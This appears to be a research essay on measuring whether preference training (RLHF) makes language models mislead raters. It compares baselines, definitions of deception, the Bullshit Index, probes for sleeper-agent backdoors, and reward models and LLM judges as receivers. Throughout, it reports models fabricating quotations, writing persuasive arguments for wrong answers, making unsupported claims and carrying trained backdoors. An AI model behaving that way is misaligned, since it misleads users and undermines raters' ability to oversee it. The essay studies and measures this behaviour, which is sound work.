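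*p*(*M* | *S*₁) / *p*(*M* | *S*₂) = [*q*(*M* | *S*₁) / *q*(*M* | *S*₂)] × [*Z*(*S*₂) / *Z*(*S*₁)]

The left side is the signal's likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the signal favors the first state over the second. Training multiplies every signal's ratio by the same factor, so it can make all the signals weaker or stronger evidence for a state without changing their order.

In the polished-argument example, we treat the model's answer as fixed, so the signal is only the argument. If a polished argument earns 1.8*β* more reward than a plain one, training multiplies the odds of a polished argument by about 6.

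| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a polished argument | 80% | 96% |
| Wrong answers with a polished argument | 20% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio of polish, right to wrong | 4 | 1.6 |
| Likelihood ratio of plainness, right to wrong | 0.25 | 0.1 |

Both ratios fall to 0.4 times their old values. With a prior of 0.5, a rater who knows the new habits has a credence of 0.62 after a polished argument, which is below the two-thirds needed to accept the answer. A rater who knows only the old habits still has a credence of 0.8 and accepts it.

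A larger reward for polish would push the ratio of the signal that most favors "right" toward 1 but never below it. If that signal came to favor "wrong", every other signal would too, and the probabilities in both states could not add up to 1. Signals in the middle, however, can switch from favoring one state to favoring the other. With the same factor of 0.4, a ratio of 2 would fall to 0.8, so a mild sign of a right answer would become a mild sign of a wrong one.

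If the reference policy's signals carry no information, every ratio is 1 and stays at 1. Wen and colleagues' reading task was close to this, because the shortened story usually did not contain enough to answer the question. Raters who knew the models' habits would have learned almost nothing from either model, but neither would have misled them much. The actual raters wrongly accepted more of the trained model's answers because they overestimated how well its arguments supported them.

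This result assumes that training reaches the optimum exactly, which real training does not. It also applies to individual outputs, whereas raters learn about types of output, such as arguments with quotations. If the reward favors the particular quotations that mostly accompany wrong answers, the ratio for the whole type can fall further than the common factor implies. If the reward model has access to the state, the factor differs between signals, so training can make the signals more informative.

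### Was the earlier model honest?

There are good reasons to doubt it, at least in the reading task. The model before RLHF also fabricated evidence, though less convincingly. It had learned to argue from examples in the debate experiment by Michael and colleagues, in which experts deliberately defended both right and wrong options. Wen and colleagues do not say whether they removed the arguments for wrong options. If they kept them, the model learned from people trying to persuade a judge of a falsehood, and some of its sophistry came from imitation.

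Even training on arguments for correct options could have taught the model to fabricate. Wen and colleagues list only the question and the options as input for this stage. The input may also have included a shortened story that they didn't list, but a model trained to imitate arguments about a text has to invent details when most or all of the text is missing.

Chandna and colleagues found that the released version of this model also answered "B" 88.5% of the time. Fallis and Lewis compare sending the same signal in every state to staying silent. By that standard, the model was nearly silent about which option was right, even though it argued at length for one of them.

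The argument for calling the model honest before preference training is that nobody had yet rewarded it for winning approval. Its mistakes were also easier to spot than the trained model's. In the programming task, it had learned only from correct solutions, so it had no examples of how to disguise a bad program. But Chandna and colleagues measured its accuracy at only about 35%.

The programming model therefore seems a reasonable example of an honest but weak sender, while the reading model is better described as uninformative and sometimes misleading. The models before and after RLHF can still be compared, because a baseline doesn't have to be honest to show a change. But a rise in false acceptance can't show that misleading behavior began with RLHF, and if there had been no rise, the trained model could still have been dishonest.

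### Questions that both models got wrong

Wen and colleagues avoided a selection effect by calculating false acceptance only on questions that both models got wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers before training. Raters accept 20% of the 50 with blatant errors and 60% of the 50 with subtle ones. Training corrects 40 of the blatant errors and changes nothing else. The false acceptance rate across all wrong answers then rises from 40% to about 53%, even though raters are no more likely to accept any of the remaining errors.

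| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of each model's own wrong answers | 40% | 53% |
| Acceptance on the 60 questions both models got wrong | 53% | 53% |
| Number of wrong answers accepted | 40 | 32 |

The rate in the first row rose because the easily spotted errors had gone. No wrong answer became more convincing, and raters accepted fewer wrong answers. Restricting the comparison to errors both models make correctly shows no change.

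Restricting the comparison to shared errors leaves out the errors that training introduces and those it corrects, both of which matter to users. The questions that both models get wrong may also be unusual. If both reading models chose "B" 88.5% of the time regardless of the story, and did so independently, "A" would be the right answer to about 98% of these questions. A rater with a slight preference for one letter would then distort both false-acceptance rates, though not necessarily the difference between them.

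Training also affects which questions enter the sample. If training teaches a model to choose the option it can defend best, the model's remaining errors will be on questions where the wrong option is easy to defend. Researchers could avoid this by choosing the questions in advance and having both models argue for the wrong option on all of them. That would measure how persuasive the models are when assigned a wrong answer, but not how often they choose one.

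### A model trained on correctness

Another possible baseline is the set of models that Wen and colleagues rewarded for true correctness. The false-acceptance rate rose much less for these models than for those trained with the flawed rewards. Raters judged them on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the raters who judged programs became better calibrated.

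Unlike the model before RLHF, the correctness-trained model controls for the effects of reinforcement learning itself, which might change a model's style or fluency in ways that affect raters. The correctness-trained and preference-trained models differ only in their reward, so a difference between them points to the reward as the cause. The correctness-trained model is also the nearest available substitute for Lang and colleagues' optimal policy.

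The model trained with the correctness reward is a weaker control for the reading task than for programming. That reward ignored the argument, so the model had no reason to argue well, which explains why raters found its arguments unconvincing. The comparison shows the effect of rewarding plausible arguments instead of ignoring arguments, but not the effect of rewarding sound ones. A better control would be trained with a judge who has the full story and rewards both the right option and accurate support for it.

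### Silence and full disclosure

Fallis and Lewis compare a sender's strategy with two alternatives, saying nothing and always revealing the truth. Both can also serve as baselines for the receiver's beliefs. In the earlier protocol, the raters who see no argument provide the silent baseline, which does not depend on what an earlier model would have written.

Researchers have to decide what to show raters in the silent group. They might show only the question, or the answer without its argument. A refusal by the model would be a poor substitute for either, because raters may infer that a model that usually answers found the question too hard. For the same reason, raters in the silent group should not expect a message.

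If the baseline were full disclosure, raters would be given the truth, and almost any other message would look bad by comparison. A model that raised a rater's credence in the truth from 0.5 to 0.8 would fall short even though it had helped. Full disclosure is more useful as a measure of what an honest sender could have achieved. Researchers could show raters the decisive passage in the reading task, and a test that the program fails in the programming task. If raters given this help reach a credence of only 0.85, a model that brings them to 0.8 has done well.

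### What the reader would conclude with more time

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) uses the reader's considered judgment as the baseline. Under its definition, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move the reader's beliefs further from those they would endorse in semi-ideal conditions, where they have been given all the relevant information available to humanity and enough time to think, given the question's difficulty.

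Tarsney avoids using truth as the standard because he does not want developers or regulators to decide what people ought to believe. A standard based on justified belief could let a system hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects to preserve a justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. His standard would count hiding the evidence as deception if it left readers further from what they would conclude after seeing it.

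The two standards can conflict. Suppose option A is right, but a careful reader would give it a credence of only 0.7 on the available evidence. An argument raises a reader's credence from 0.6 to 0.95. The log score improves by 0.66 bits, so the argument informed the reader about the truth. But it is deceptive by Tarsney's standard because it left the reader far more confident than the evidence warrants. A true statement that corrects a mistake the reader would have made even after careful study can also count as deceptive by his standard.

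To measure deception in this sense, researchers would compare people's beliefs before reading the model's output, after reading it, and in semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney says this is "not remotely realistic to do at scale", since even one model would take thousands of hours. The comparison would be much easier for Wen and colleagues' reading task, where nearly all the relevant information is in a single passage. If raters needed 20 minutes to finish reading and reconsider, 250 questions would take about 83 hours, compared with 150 hours for the whole original study. The dataset's untimed readers already provide an approximation, though Tarsney's standard depends on what the misled raters themselves would conclude.

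Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that behavioral definitions such as Tarsney's include simpler and less dangerous forms of deception. Tarsney's definition also has no benefit condition, so a chance mistake by the model before RLHF counts the same as a trick that training has reinforced. Researchers could use this definition instead of the truth as the standard for judging a signal, but they would still need a reference policy to find out what training changed.

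### Combining the baselines

The earlier protocol already compares arguments from the model before RLHF, arguments from the approval-trained model, and no argument. Adding a group that reads the correctness-trained model's arguments would cover most of these comparisons in one experiment.

If only the approval-trained model leaves raters further from the truth than the model before RLHF does, its reward is the likely cause. If both trained models do so by the same amount, the cause is probably something they share, such as greater fluency. If the model before RLHF already leaves raters further from the truth than they would be with no argument, researchers should look for the origin of the misleading behavior in earlier stages of training.

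## Whether the model must know that its answer is wrong

A model can leave raters further from the truth than any baseline does, even if it had no way to tell that its answer was wrong. Most people would call that a mistake, or perhaps a bluff, but not a lie. Formal definitions of deception disagree about whether it counts, because they require different things of the sender.

### What a firefly has to know

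The argument that knowledge is unnecessary is based on animal deception. Fallis and Lewis point out that fireflies and butterflies are too simple to have intentions about what others believe, but have evolved to mislead predators or prey. A firefly that imitates another species' mating flash does not know that the flash is false. If it can still deceive its prey, a language model should also be able to deceive without knowing that its answer is wrong.

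The sender in a sender-receiver game observes the state before it sends anything. Fallis and Lewis note that from the sender's standpoint, every state has a probability of either 0 or 1. Sobel also assumes that the sender sees the state. A model that answers questions about a story it has not read has not observed the state.

The animal examples leave the question open, because a sender can observe a state in this sense without knowing anything. Its signal only has to vary with the state. Fireflies meet this condition without any beliefs, since an empty patch of forest produces no flashes. A harmless butterfly cannot change its wings, but its harmlessness is a fact about the butterfly itself, so wing color can still vary with the state across a population. These cases show that a sender can deceive without beliefs, but not that it can deceive about something unconnected to its signals.

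### A sender that cannot see the state

The reading task in Wen and colleagues' study comes close to that situation. Chandna and colleagues found that the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer 86–88% of the questions. A model that used the remaining information perfectly and guessed on the other questions would have been right about 56% or 57% of the time. The actual model was right about 52% of the time before RLHF and 50% after.

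Suppose a model sends a signal *M* equally often in every state, so that P(*M* | *S*) = P(*M*). Then

P(*S* | *M*) = P(*S*) × P(*M* | *S*) / P(*M*) = P(*S*)

A receiver who knows the model's habits should therefore stay at a credence of 0.50 if the model is 50% accurate, however eloquent its argument, and move only to 0.52 if it is 52% accurate. Raters who moved toward the model's wrong answers were overrating its arguments, except to the extent that they moved because of what they learned from the passage.

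Sobel describes an extreme case called a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender sends the same message in every state and the receiver ignores it. If the message is "B is right", it is a lie by his definition whenever A is right, but it doesn't deceive the receiver, who ignores it.

The raters responded to the messages, so the question is whether exploiting their error counts as deception. It does not if the receiver's probabilities are read as frequencies. If they are read as credences, the answers did mislead the raters, but it may seem unfair to blame the sender for an inference the receiver should not have made, just as we would not say that a cliff deceived a hiker who saw a face in it.

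If training made an argument more common because the argument exploited a weakness shared by the reward model and the raters, then the raters' error helps explain why they received it. By contrast, when hikers see a face in a cliff, their error does not explain the cliff's shape. The benefit condition can therefore separate deception from accident even when the sender has no access to the state.

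A closer comparison is a poker player who bets heavily without looking at their cards. The bet is a signal that doesn't depend on their hand, but an opponent who assumes the player has looked may fold, and most people would call the bet a bluff. It misleads the opponent about what the player has seen, and therefore about the hand.

The reading task has the same structure if we add a state for whether the model had the relevant part of the story. An argument full of quotations suggests that it did. The model's input determined this state, so the policy could in principle have responded to it by writing that the text did not contain the answer. The reward models could not tell when such an admission was justified, because they did not have the story. Nobody asked the raters whether they thought the model had read the passage, but they had little reason to doubt it.

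An uninformed sender can also harm a receiver who makes no error, because reading a worthless argument uses up part of a rater's three minutes. If a rater would have reached a credence of 0.70 in the truth by searching the passage alone, but reaches only 0.65 because of the lost time, the loss is 0.11 bits, even though the rater gave the argument no weight. A comparison of raters who saw an argument with raters who saw none would include this loss, so a small difference between the groups is weak evidence of deception.

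### Judging a signal by the sender's own credences

An intermediate standard requires the sender to have credences but not to know the truth. A signal is deceptive if, by the sender's own credences, it raises the receiver's expected surprise at the truth. Surprise is the log score with its sign reversed, so a receiver who gave the true state a credence of 1/4 is surprised by 2 bits. If the sender's credence in option A is *p* and the receiver's is *q*, the expected surprise is

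−*p* log₂ *q* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *q*)

Suppose the sender has no idea which option is right, so *p* is 1/2, and its argument raises the receiver's credence in A from 1/2 to 3/4. The expected surprise rises from 1 bit to 0.5 × 0.415 + 0.5 × 2, or about 1.21 bits. The argument is therefore deceptive just by making the receiver overconfident, even though the sender knows of no falsehood in it and thinks it equally likely to move the receiver toward the truth or away from it.

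Sincere mistakes also don't count as deception under this standard. If the sender's credence in A is 0.95 and A is wrong, the same shift in the receiver's credence from 1/2 to 3/4 lowers the receiver's expected surprise, calculated from the sender's credence, from 1 bit to 0.49. The sender therefore expected the argument to help the receiver, even though it was misleading.

This criterion is lenient toward exaggeration, however. A sender with a credence of 0.8 in A can raise a receiver's credence from 0.5 to as high as 0.96 without pushing the expected surprise above its initial 1 bit. Raising it only to 0.8 would have reduced the expected surprise to 0.72 bits. A stricter version could compare the signal with that honest alternative, much as Sobel compares a message with others that the sender could have sent.

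To apply the standard literally, researchers would need the model's credences about the answer and its predictions of how raters will respond. They could replace the predictions with raters' measured credences and then use the same arithmetic as for a divided panel of experts, with the model's credences in place of the panel's. They wouldn't need to know the right answer, but the result would show only that the argument made raters more confident than the model, not that the model had predicted this.

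### Definitions that require a belief or a goal

The survey *AI Deception* counts a signal as deceptive if the receiver's action benefits or could benefit the signaler, the action is a rational response to the receiver's belief, and that belief is "objectively misaligned with the signaler's belief".

The belief condition can count helpful behavior as deception. Suppose a model has not seen the story and has a credence of 1/2 in each option, but tells a rater which page to check. The rater finds the answer there, becomes nearly certain of it and gives the model a high rating. The model gains, the rater acts rationally, and the rater's belief now differs from the model's, even though the model has only helped. The expected-surprise standard avoids this result because the model could expect the page to move the rater toward the truth.

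The survey also suggests three observable signs that a false statement is deceptive rather than a hallucination. The statement becomes more likely when it is more useful to the signaler, recurs reliably in similar contexts, and affects the receiver's beliefs and actions in controlled experiments. None of these signs depends on what the signaler believes, and a model with no information about the answer could make false statements that have all three. The signs therefore cannot show that the survey's own belief condition is met.

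*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a definition from causal games, which represent players' decisions and their effects as a network of causes. A sender deceives a receiver about a claim if it intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver has a false belief about the claim, and the sender does not believe the claim. In the paper's example, a weak army defends its position so that an enemy will think it is strong and not attack. The defense is intentional because the weak army would retreat if the enemy were certain not to attack.

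This definition requires only that the sender does not believe the claim, so a sender with no opinion can deceive. But under this definition, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it were certain of it. A model that always argues confidently for B might therefore count as believing B, in which case it would not be deceiving. Researchers would have to look for some other behavior that reveals what the model accepts.

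In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) requires a system to have goals, but not beliefs, to be capable of deception. The system must at least be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Dung then compares capable systems on five dimensions, including skill and how explicit the deception is. According to Berger, Dung counts a system as having a goal whenever attributing one helps to explain or predict what the system does.

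Berger thinks such accounts confuse deception with error. In one example, a model has learned from mistaken forum posts that a seahorse emoji exists. It tells a user that the emoji exists and convinces them by linking to one of the posts. If the model has the goal of satisfying users, the user's false belief serves that goal, but the model has reported what it represents as true.

Berger defines weaker substitutes, called g-beliefs and g-desires, to exclude this case without attributing human beliefs to models. These are internal states that together guide behavior so that it tends to bring about what the system g-desires if its g-beliefs are true. Changing either state must be able to change the behavior. A thermostat qualifies and a table does not, because a thermostat has a measured temperature and a target that people can change independently.

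Berger calls deception strategic only if the sender g-believes that the claim is false, g-desires that the receiver accept it, and g-believes that its behavior will have this effect. These states must also cause the behavior. This excludes flattery that a model produces only because training penalized disagreement.

Functional accounts like Artiga and Paternotte's are at the other end, and require only that something has the function of misleading and does mislead. The sender's beliefs matter only as evidence of what the function is. Krstić prefers such accounts because they also cover deceivers that send no signal, which signaling accounts cannot explain.

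The table applies each account to two models that mislead a receiver. One has no story and argues for B, with a credence of 1/2 in each option. The other is the model that is wrong about the emoji.

| Account | Required of the sender | No story, argues for B | Wrong about the emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise | Credences about the state and the receiver's response | Deceptive if it makes the receiver overconfident | Not deceptive |
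| *AI Deception* | A gain, and a belief that differs from the receiver's | Deceptive if a credence of 1/2 counts as a belief | Not deceptive |
| Causal games | An intention to cause the decision, and no belief in the claim | Depends on which behavior reveals belief | Not deceptive |
| Dung | A goal that the false belief serves | Can be deceptive | Can be deceptive |
| Berger | A g-belief that the claim is false, and a g-desire to have it accepted | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
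| Krstić | Behavior with the function of misleading | Deceptive if the argument has that function | Deceptive only if the answer has that function |

Berger argues for the stricter definition partly because a system that tracks what people believe can tailor its behavior to each of them, and so is more likely to succeed. That is a good reason to study strategic deception separately. But Berger also quotes Tarsney's reply that a persuasive system is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". The raters who accepted invented quotations illustrate Tarsney's point.

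Requiring the sender to disbelieve its own message has another weakness for preference-trained models, because training can change a model's beliefs as well as its statements. Berger gives the example of a model trained to satisfy users, where a false g-belief that all their ideas are brilliant could be useful to the model. Its praise would then be sincere, so a definition with this requirement would not count it as deceptive, although developers would have the same reason to object to it as to insincere praise. A functional definition therefore seems more useful for studying the effects of RLHF, with the model's beliefs reported separately where researchers can measure them.

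### How closely claims follow beliefs

Liang and colleagues measured whether RLHF weakens the connection between what a model represents as true and what it claims. They follow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who described bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth, and call their measure the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = [(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / *σ*] × √(*c*(1 − *c*))

Here *μ*₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, *μ*₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, *σ* is the standard deviation of its beliefs, *c* is the share of statements it claims are true, and *r* is the correlation between belief and claim. The index is near 1 when the model's claims are almost unrelated to its beliefs, and near 0 when they follow its beliefs closely or consistently reverse them, as a systematic liar's would.

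The researchers applied the index to their shopping scenarios. They measured the chatbot's belief by asking it a multiple-choice question and recording the probability it assigned to the first token of each answer. The index rose from 0.379 before RLHF to 0.665 after it, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase was 0.216 to 0.355.

To illustrate the size of this change with invented numbers, suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to half of the statements and 0.1 to the other half. If it asserts 90% of the likely statements and 30% of the unlikely ones, its index is 0.39. If these shares rise to 98% and 75%, its index rises to 0.66.

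Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. Their evidence is that RLHF increased positive claims most where the model's measured belief was low. The belief measure is uncertain, because RLHF may have changed how the model answers multiple-choice questions. Even so, the same model gave conflicting answers in two settings, and the conflict grew with training.

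The index also doesn't measure exaggeration. A model that claims statements are true when its belief is 0.6 and false when its belief is 0.4 scores a perfect 0. But if its unqualified "yes" raises a customer's belief from 0.5 to 0.95, the customer's expected surprise, calculated using the model's belief of 0.6, rises from 1 bit to 1.77 bits. If a model claims that everything is true, the index is undefined, because there are no negative claims to compare with the positive ones.

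The researchers also measured how strongly the chatbot's claims depended on the contents of its table of product features, which can be done without reading the chatbot's beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association fell from 0.575 before RLHF to 0.269 after.

In the same experiment, RLHF multiplied the odds of a positive claim by about 16 when the table showed that the feature was absent, and by about 21 when the entry was blank, leaving the chatbot without the relevant fact. The difference was statistically significant. A definition of deception that requires the model to know its claim is false would leave out the blank-entry cases, where training increased the odds of an unsupported claim most.

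### Probing for knowledge of the error

Wen and colleagues examined their programming model with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as input. An earlier study had used a probe to detect flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write such programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt.

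The earlier probe needed only two example texts. In both, someone asks an assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. Subtracting the activations for one text from those for the other gives a direction, and the probe scores each program by its position along that direction. Given a flawed program and a sound one, it would rank them correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

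Wen and colleagues strengthened the method by training a small neural network on the activations. The probe worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than chance on the model they had trained with RLHF. This failure is more convincing because they tried many settings and reported the best result, which favors the probe.

The model may still have had information about its errors despite the failure. A sleeper agent is easy to probe because the trigger switches it between two ways of writing programs, and a probe can detect that switch without detecting any knowledge that a program is wrong. RLHF probably created no such switch, and an assistant's answer about its own helpfulness has no obvious connection to a bug in a program.

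A more direct test would be to train a probe on programs already labeled correct or faulty, then try it on new programs from before and after RLHF. If it worked on both, the activations would contain information about correctness even while the model was writing faulty programs. If it failed on both, it would be more plausible that the model did not know its programs were faulty.

### Separating dishonesty from error by comparing answers

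In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) tried to separate dishonesty from error without looking inside the model. They gave 16 language models lists of invented people that showed who could contact whom, then asked whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. Longer chains made the questions harder. The prompts gave the models no reason to deceive.

The "deceptive behavior" score is the probability that a model gets a hard question about a chain wrong but, in the same conversation, gets a simpler question about part of that chain right. The simpler answer stands in for the model's belief. A model that is consistently mistaken would get both wrong. The "deceptive intention" score compares accuracy on equally difficult questions with opposite correct answers. If a model is right 90% of the time when a chain is complete and 45% when it is broken,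 the score is the natural logarithm of 90/45, or 0.69. Reworded questions with reversed answers cancel any general preference for "yes" or "no".

For most models, the behavior and intention scores both rose as the questions became harder, and larger models did not always score lower. Wu and colleagues accept that neither score alone is enough to show deception, because random guessing on hard questions can raise the behavior score and a systematic hallucination can raise the intention score. They treat high values on both as strong evidence of deception.

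An ordinary shortcut could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model can follow short chains but treats long ones as complete. It will answer the simple question correctly and the hard one wrongly, and its errors will all point in the same direction. Both scores will be high, although the model has only failed to combine information it has. The study gives good evidence of inconsistency, but a hidden objective is only one explanation.

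### Doubts about reading beliefs at all

Some philosophers doubt that probes or multiple-choice questions measure beliefs. Berger reviews four criteria that an internal state might have to meet to count as a belief. It should be accurate on subjects where the model answers competently, coherent with the model's other beliefs, and similar in form across subjects. The model should also use it to produce its answers. A probe that predicts whether a program is faulty shows that the information is present, but the model might never use it. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

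A belief may also not correspond to any single direction in the model's activations. It could be spread across many parts of the computation, and a probe that looks for one direction would miss it. Researchers have found a direction that reliably makes a model refuse requests, which is a reason to hope that beliefs have directions too.

Another possibility is that the beliefs belong to a character that the model plays. If a model plays a confident expert, the probability it assigns to an answer might reflect how likely that expert would think the answer is. *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026) examines the view that language models simulate characters, which would explain their human-like behavior without attributing mental states to the models themselves. According to the paper, this view has many versions, researchers apply them inconsistently, and it is unclear what they predict or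 how experiments could distinguish them.

Researchers can still make progress by controlling what the model has read and comparing its answers in different settings. In the reading task, they could give it the full story, ask only for a probability for each option, and then ask for an answer with an argument. Suppose A is right but the model argues for B. If it first gave A a probability of 0.9, it has contradicted its earlier answer. If it gave each option 0.5 and then argued for B without reservation, it has bluffed. If it gave B 0.9, it was probably just mistaken.

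Researchers should also remove the decisive passage for a random half of the questions. If the model's probabilities are the same with and without the passage, they do not depend on the relevant evidence, and researchers should not treat them as the model's beliefs about the story.

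## Reward models and language-model judges as receivers

Measuring people's credences is slow. Wen and colleagues' comparison of models before and after RLHF took 150 hours of human work. A machine receiver could process the same answers in minutes. Researchers can ask it for a probability before and after every argument, and can repeat the question a thousand times, each time to a copy with no memory of earlier answers.

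The two machine receivers in common use are reward models and LLM judges. An LLM judge is a language model that researchers prompt to assess another model's answers. Both receivers produce numbers that look like credences, but a reward model's numbers concern what people prefer, and an LLM judge can give several different numbers for the same answer.

### What a difference in scores means

The earlier formula for turning a gap between two scores into a preference probability comes from the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which most reward models use. This model gives each answer a positive strength and assumes that a labeler picks an answer with a probability equal to its share of the total strength. If an answer's strength is e^*r*, where *r* is its score, the probability that a labeler prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

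e^(*r*₁) / (e^(*r*₁) + e^(*r*₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

A gap of 1.1 makes one answer about three times as strong as the other, so the probability that the stronger answer is preferred is about 3/4. Only the gap matters, because adding a constant to both scores multiplies both strengths by the same factor. Training compares only answers to the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts, and a score of 2 might be high for one question and low for another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single score has no probabilistic meaning by itself. Scores from different reward models are not comparable either. In their reruns of the reading task, Chandna and colleagues could tell from the reward curves only that the scores rose during training.

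The 0.75 is also not a credence that the first answer is right, since both answers could be wrong. Treating preference probabilities as credences can distort a measurement. Suppose option A is right, and a reward model gives the bare answers "A" and "B" the same score. Adding an argument to "B" raises its score by 1.1, so the supposed credence in the truth falls from 0.5 to 0.25, a loss of 1 bit. But an equally fluent argument for A might also add 1.1 points and bring the probability back to 0.5. If so, the reward model gives higher scores to answers that come with arguments, and the lost bit would not indicate which option it favors.

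### Turning scores into probabilities of correctness

Researchers can convert scores into probabilities if they have answers that somebody has already labeled right or wrong. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to the labels. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) gives it as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*As* + *B*))

where *s* is the score and the labeled answers determine *A* and *B*. Isotonic regression drops the S-shape and assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Neither method removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026), which calibrates a language model's preferences between hypotheses, also tries a version that takes into account how each score ranks among the candidate answers to the same question. A similar adjustment would suit reward models.

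The fitted curve holds only for answers like the labeled ones. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves a limit on an LLM judge's error rate, but the proof assumes that the labeled examples are independent draws from a single distribution. Preference training is meant to change the distribution of answers. In the earlier example, training made polished arguments more common, especially for wrong answers. If all polished answers get the same score, a curve fitted before training converts that score to 0.80, and one fitted afterward converts it to 0.62.

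These are the credences of the two raters in that example, one who had not adapted to the new model and one who had. So the choice of labeled answers determines which kind of receiver the reward model imitates. To measure how a new model affects people used to the old one, a researcher should keep the old curve.

When the same rising curve applies to every text, the choice of curve affects the size of a shift in probability but not its direction. However, a bare answer and an answer with an argument are different kinds of text, so each may need its own curve, and then the choice of curves can also change the direction.

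Process reward models come closer to giving a probability of correctness. They score each step of a solution, and researchers often interpret the score as the chance that continuing from there will lead to the right answer. These scores could show which step of a wrong argument misled the receiver. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested this interpretation in *Know What You Don't Know* by having a language model complete each partial solution many times and counting the successes. The reward models overestimated the chance of success, especially for weaker language models and for competition problems unlike those in their training data. This is partly because the chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution, and the reward model is not given that information.

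### How well reward models do

Researchers measure calibration error by grouping predictions with similar probabilities and averaging the gap between each group's predicted probability and how often the predicted outcome occurred. *RewardUQ* (2026) found errors below 10 percentage points for several types of reward model on RewardBench, a standard test. These errors are respectably low, but they are for predictions of which answer is preferred.

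In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2, a newer test where each model picks the best of four answers. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This link was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact requirements, perhaps because one small slip makes those answers wrong. Unfortunately, those are the tasks where researchers can most easily establish the truth, so they are the natural choice for studying misleading answers.

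*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports 63.8% accuracy for a new model on PPE Correctness, a set of paired answers to questions in mathematics, science, coding and other subjects. The model beat several other open reward models, but guessing would give 50%. A receiver that always stated a credence of 0.638 in its choice would gain only about 0.06 bits per question over a coin toss.

Evidence suggests that reward models respond to errors. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts matched for factual accuracy and length, and standard reward models picked the text people preferred only 52.7% of the time. The paper infers that such models mostly learn to detect objective errors, since they do much better when errors are present. But *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models had more difficulty with errors language models made naturally than with errors induced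 by a prompt. A study that planted its own errors would therefore make reward models look harder to mislead than they are.

### Three readings of a judge's confidence

Researchers can ask an LLM judge directly whether an answer is right, which avoids the problem of preferences. To get a probability, they can read the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible verdict tokens, ask it to state its confidence as a number, or run it repeatedly and count how often it gives each verdict. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that such measures are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another.

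Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a judge's confidence, but many judges now write out their reasoning before the verdict. That reasoning usually determines the verdict before the judge states it, so the probability of the verdict token reveals little about the judge's doubts. Access to these probabilities is also shrinking. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Google stopped providing them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, Anthropic has never provided them for Claude, and OpenAI provides them for GPT-5.4 only in some configurations.

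Repeated verdicts measure how consistent a judge is. A judge with a fixed bias may give the same wrong verdict ten times out of ten, which would count as complete certainty. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of how often a judge accepts an answer. If the long-run rate is 70%, the share in ten runs will typically be off by about 14 points.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested all three measures of a judge's confidence on JudgeBench, which pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o's calibration error was 39 points for stated confidence, 47 for repeated verdicts and 45 for token probabilities. The best of the 14 judges had an error of about 12 points for stated confidence. Some of the overconfidence may come from the scoring, since one model's accuracy was only 20%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

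The same judge can do much better on a different task. Hsiao asked ten models, including GPT-4o, whether texts were faithful to their sources. The calibration error of their stated confidence ranged from 8.0 points, for GPT-4o, to 17.7. With a prompt that included a warning that the judge had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue both sides, the range was 3.3 to 13.5. Nearly all of the improvement came from the warning. One sentence unrelated to the evidence can therefore change a judge's stated confidence, so researchers should keep the wording fixed across every condition.

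Hsiao also found that stated confidence was more reliable than token probabilities for recent GPT models on subjective tasks, contrary to the usual advice to prefer token probabilities. The study didn't cover mathematics or code, so the advice may still hold there.

A fourth reading comes from a probe on the judge's activations, like the one Wen and colleagues tried on their programming model. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes on verdicts already marked right or wrong. The table gives calibration errors, in percentage points, for a judge built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

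| Test | Stated confidence | Share of ten verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness (same kind of data as the probe's training) | 13.1 | 20.8 | 2.5 |
| JudgeBench (new, hard) | 14.5 | 24.3 | 7.7 |
| RewardBench (new, easier) | 4.5 | 5.2 | 6.7 |

The probe was the best by a wide margin on familiar data and was still the best on new hard questions. On easier questions it was underconfident, while the judge, which is usually overconfident, happened to be about right. So a correction learned on one set of answers can make estimates worse on another.

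Good calibration is also not enough for a receiver in a signaling study. A judge that assigns every answer a 60% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated if 60% of the answers are correct, but no argument can mislead it because its estimate never changes.

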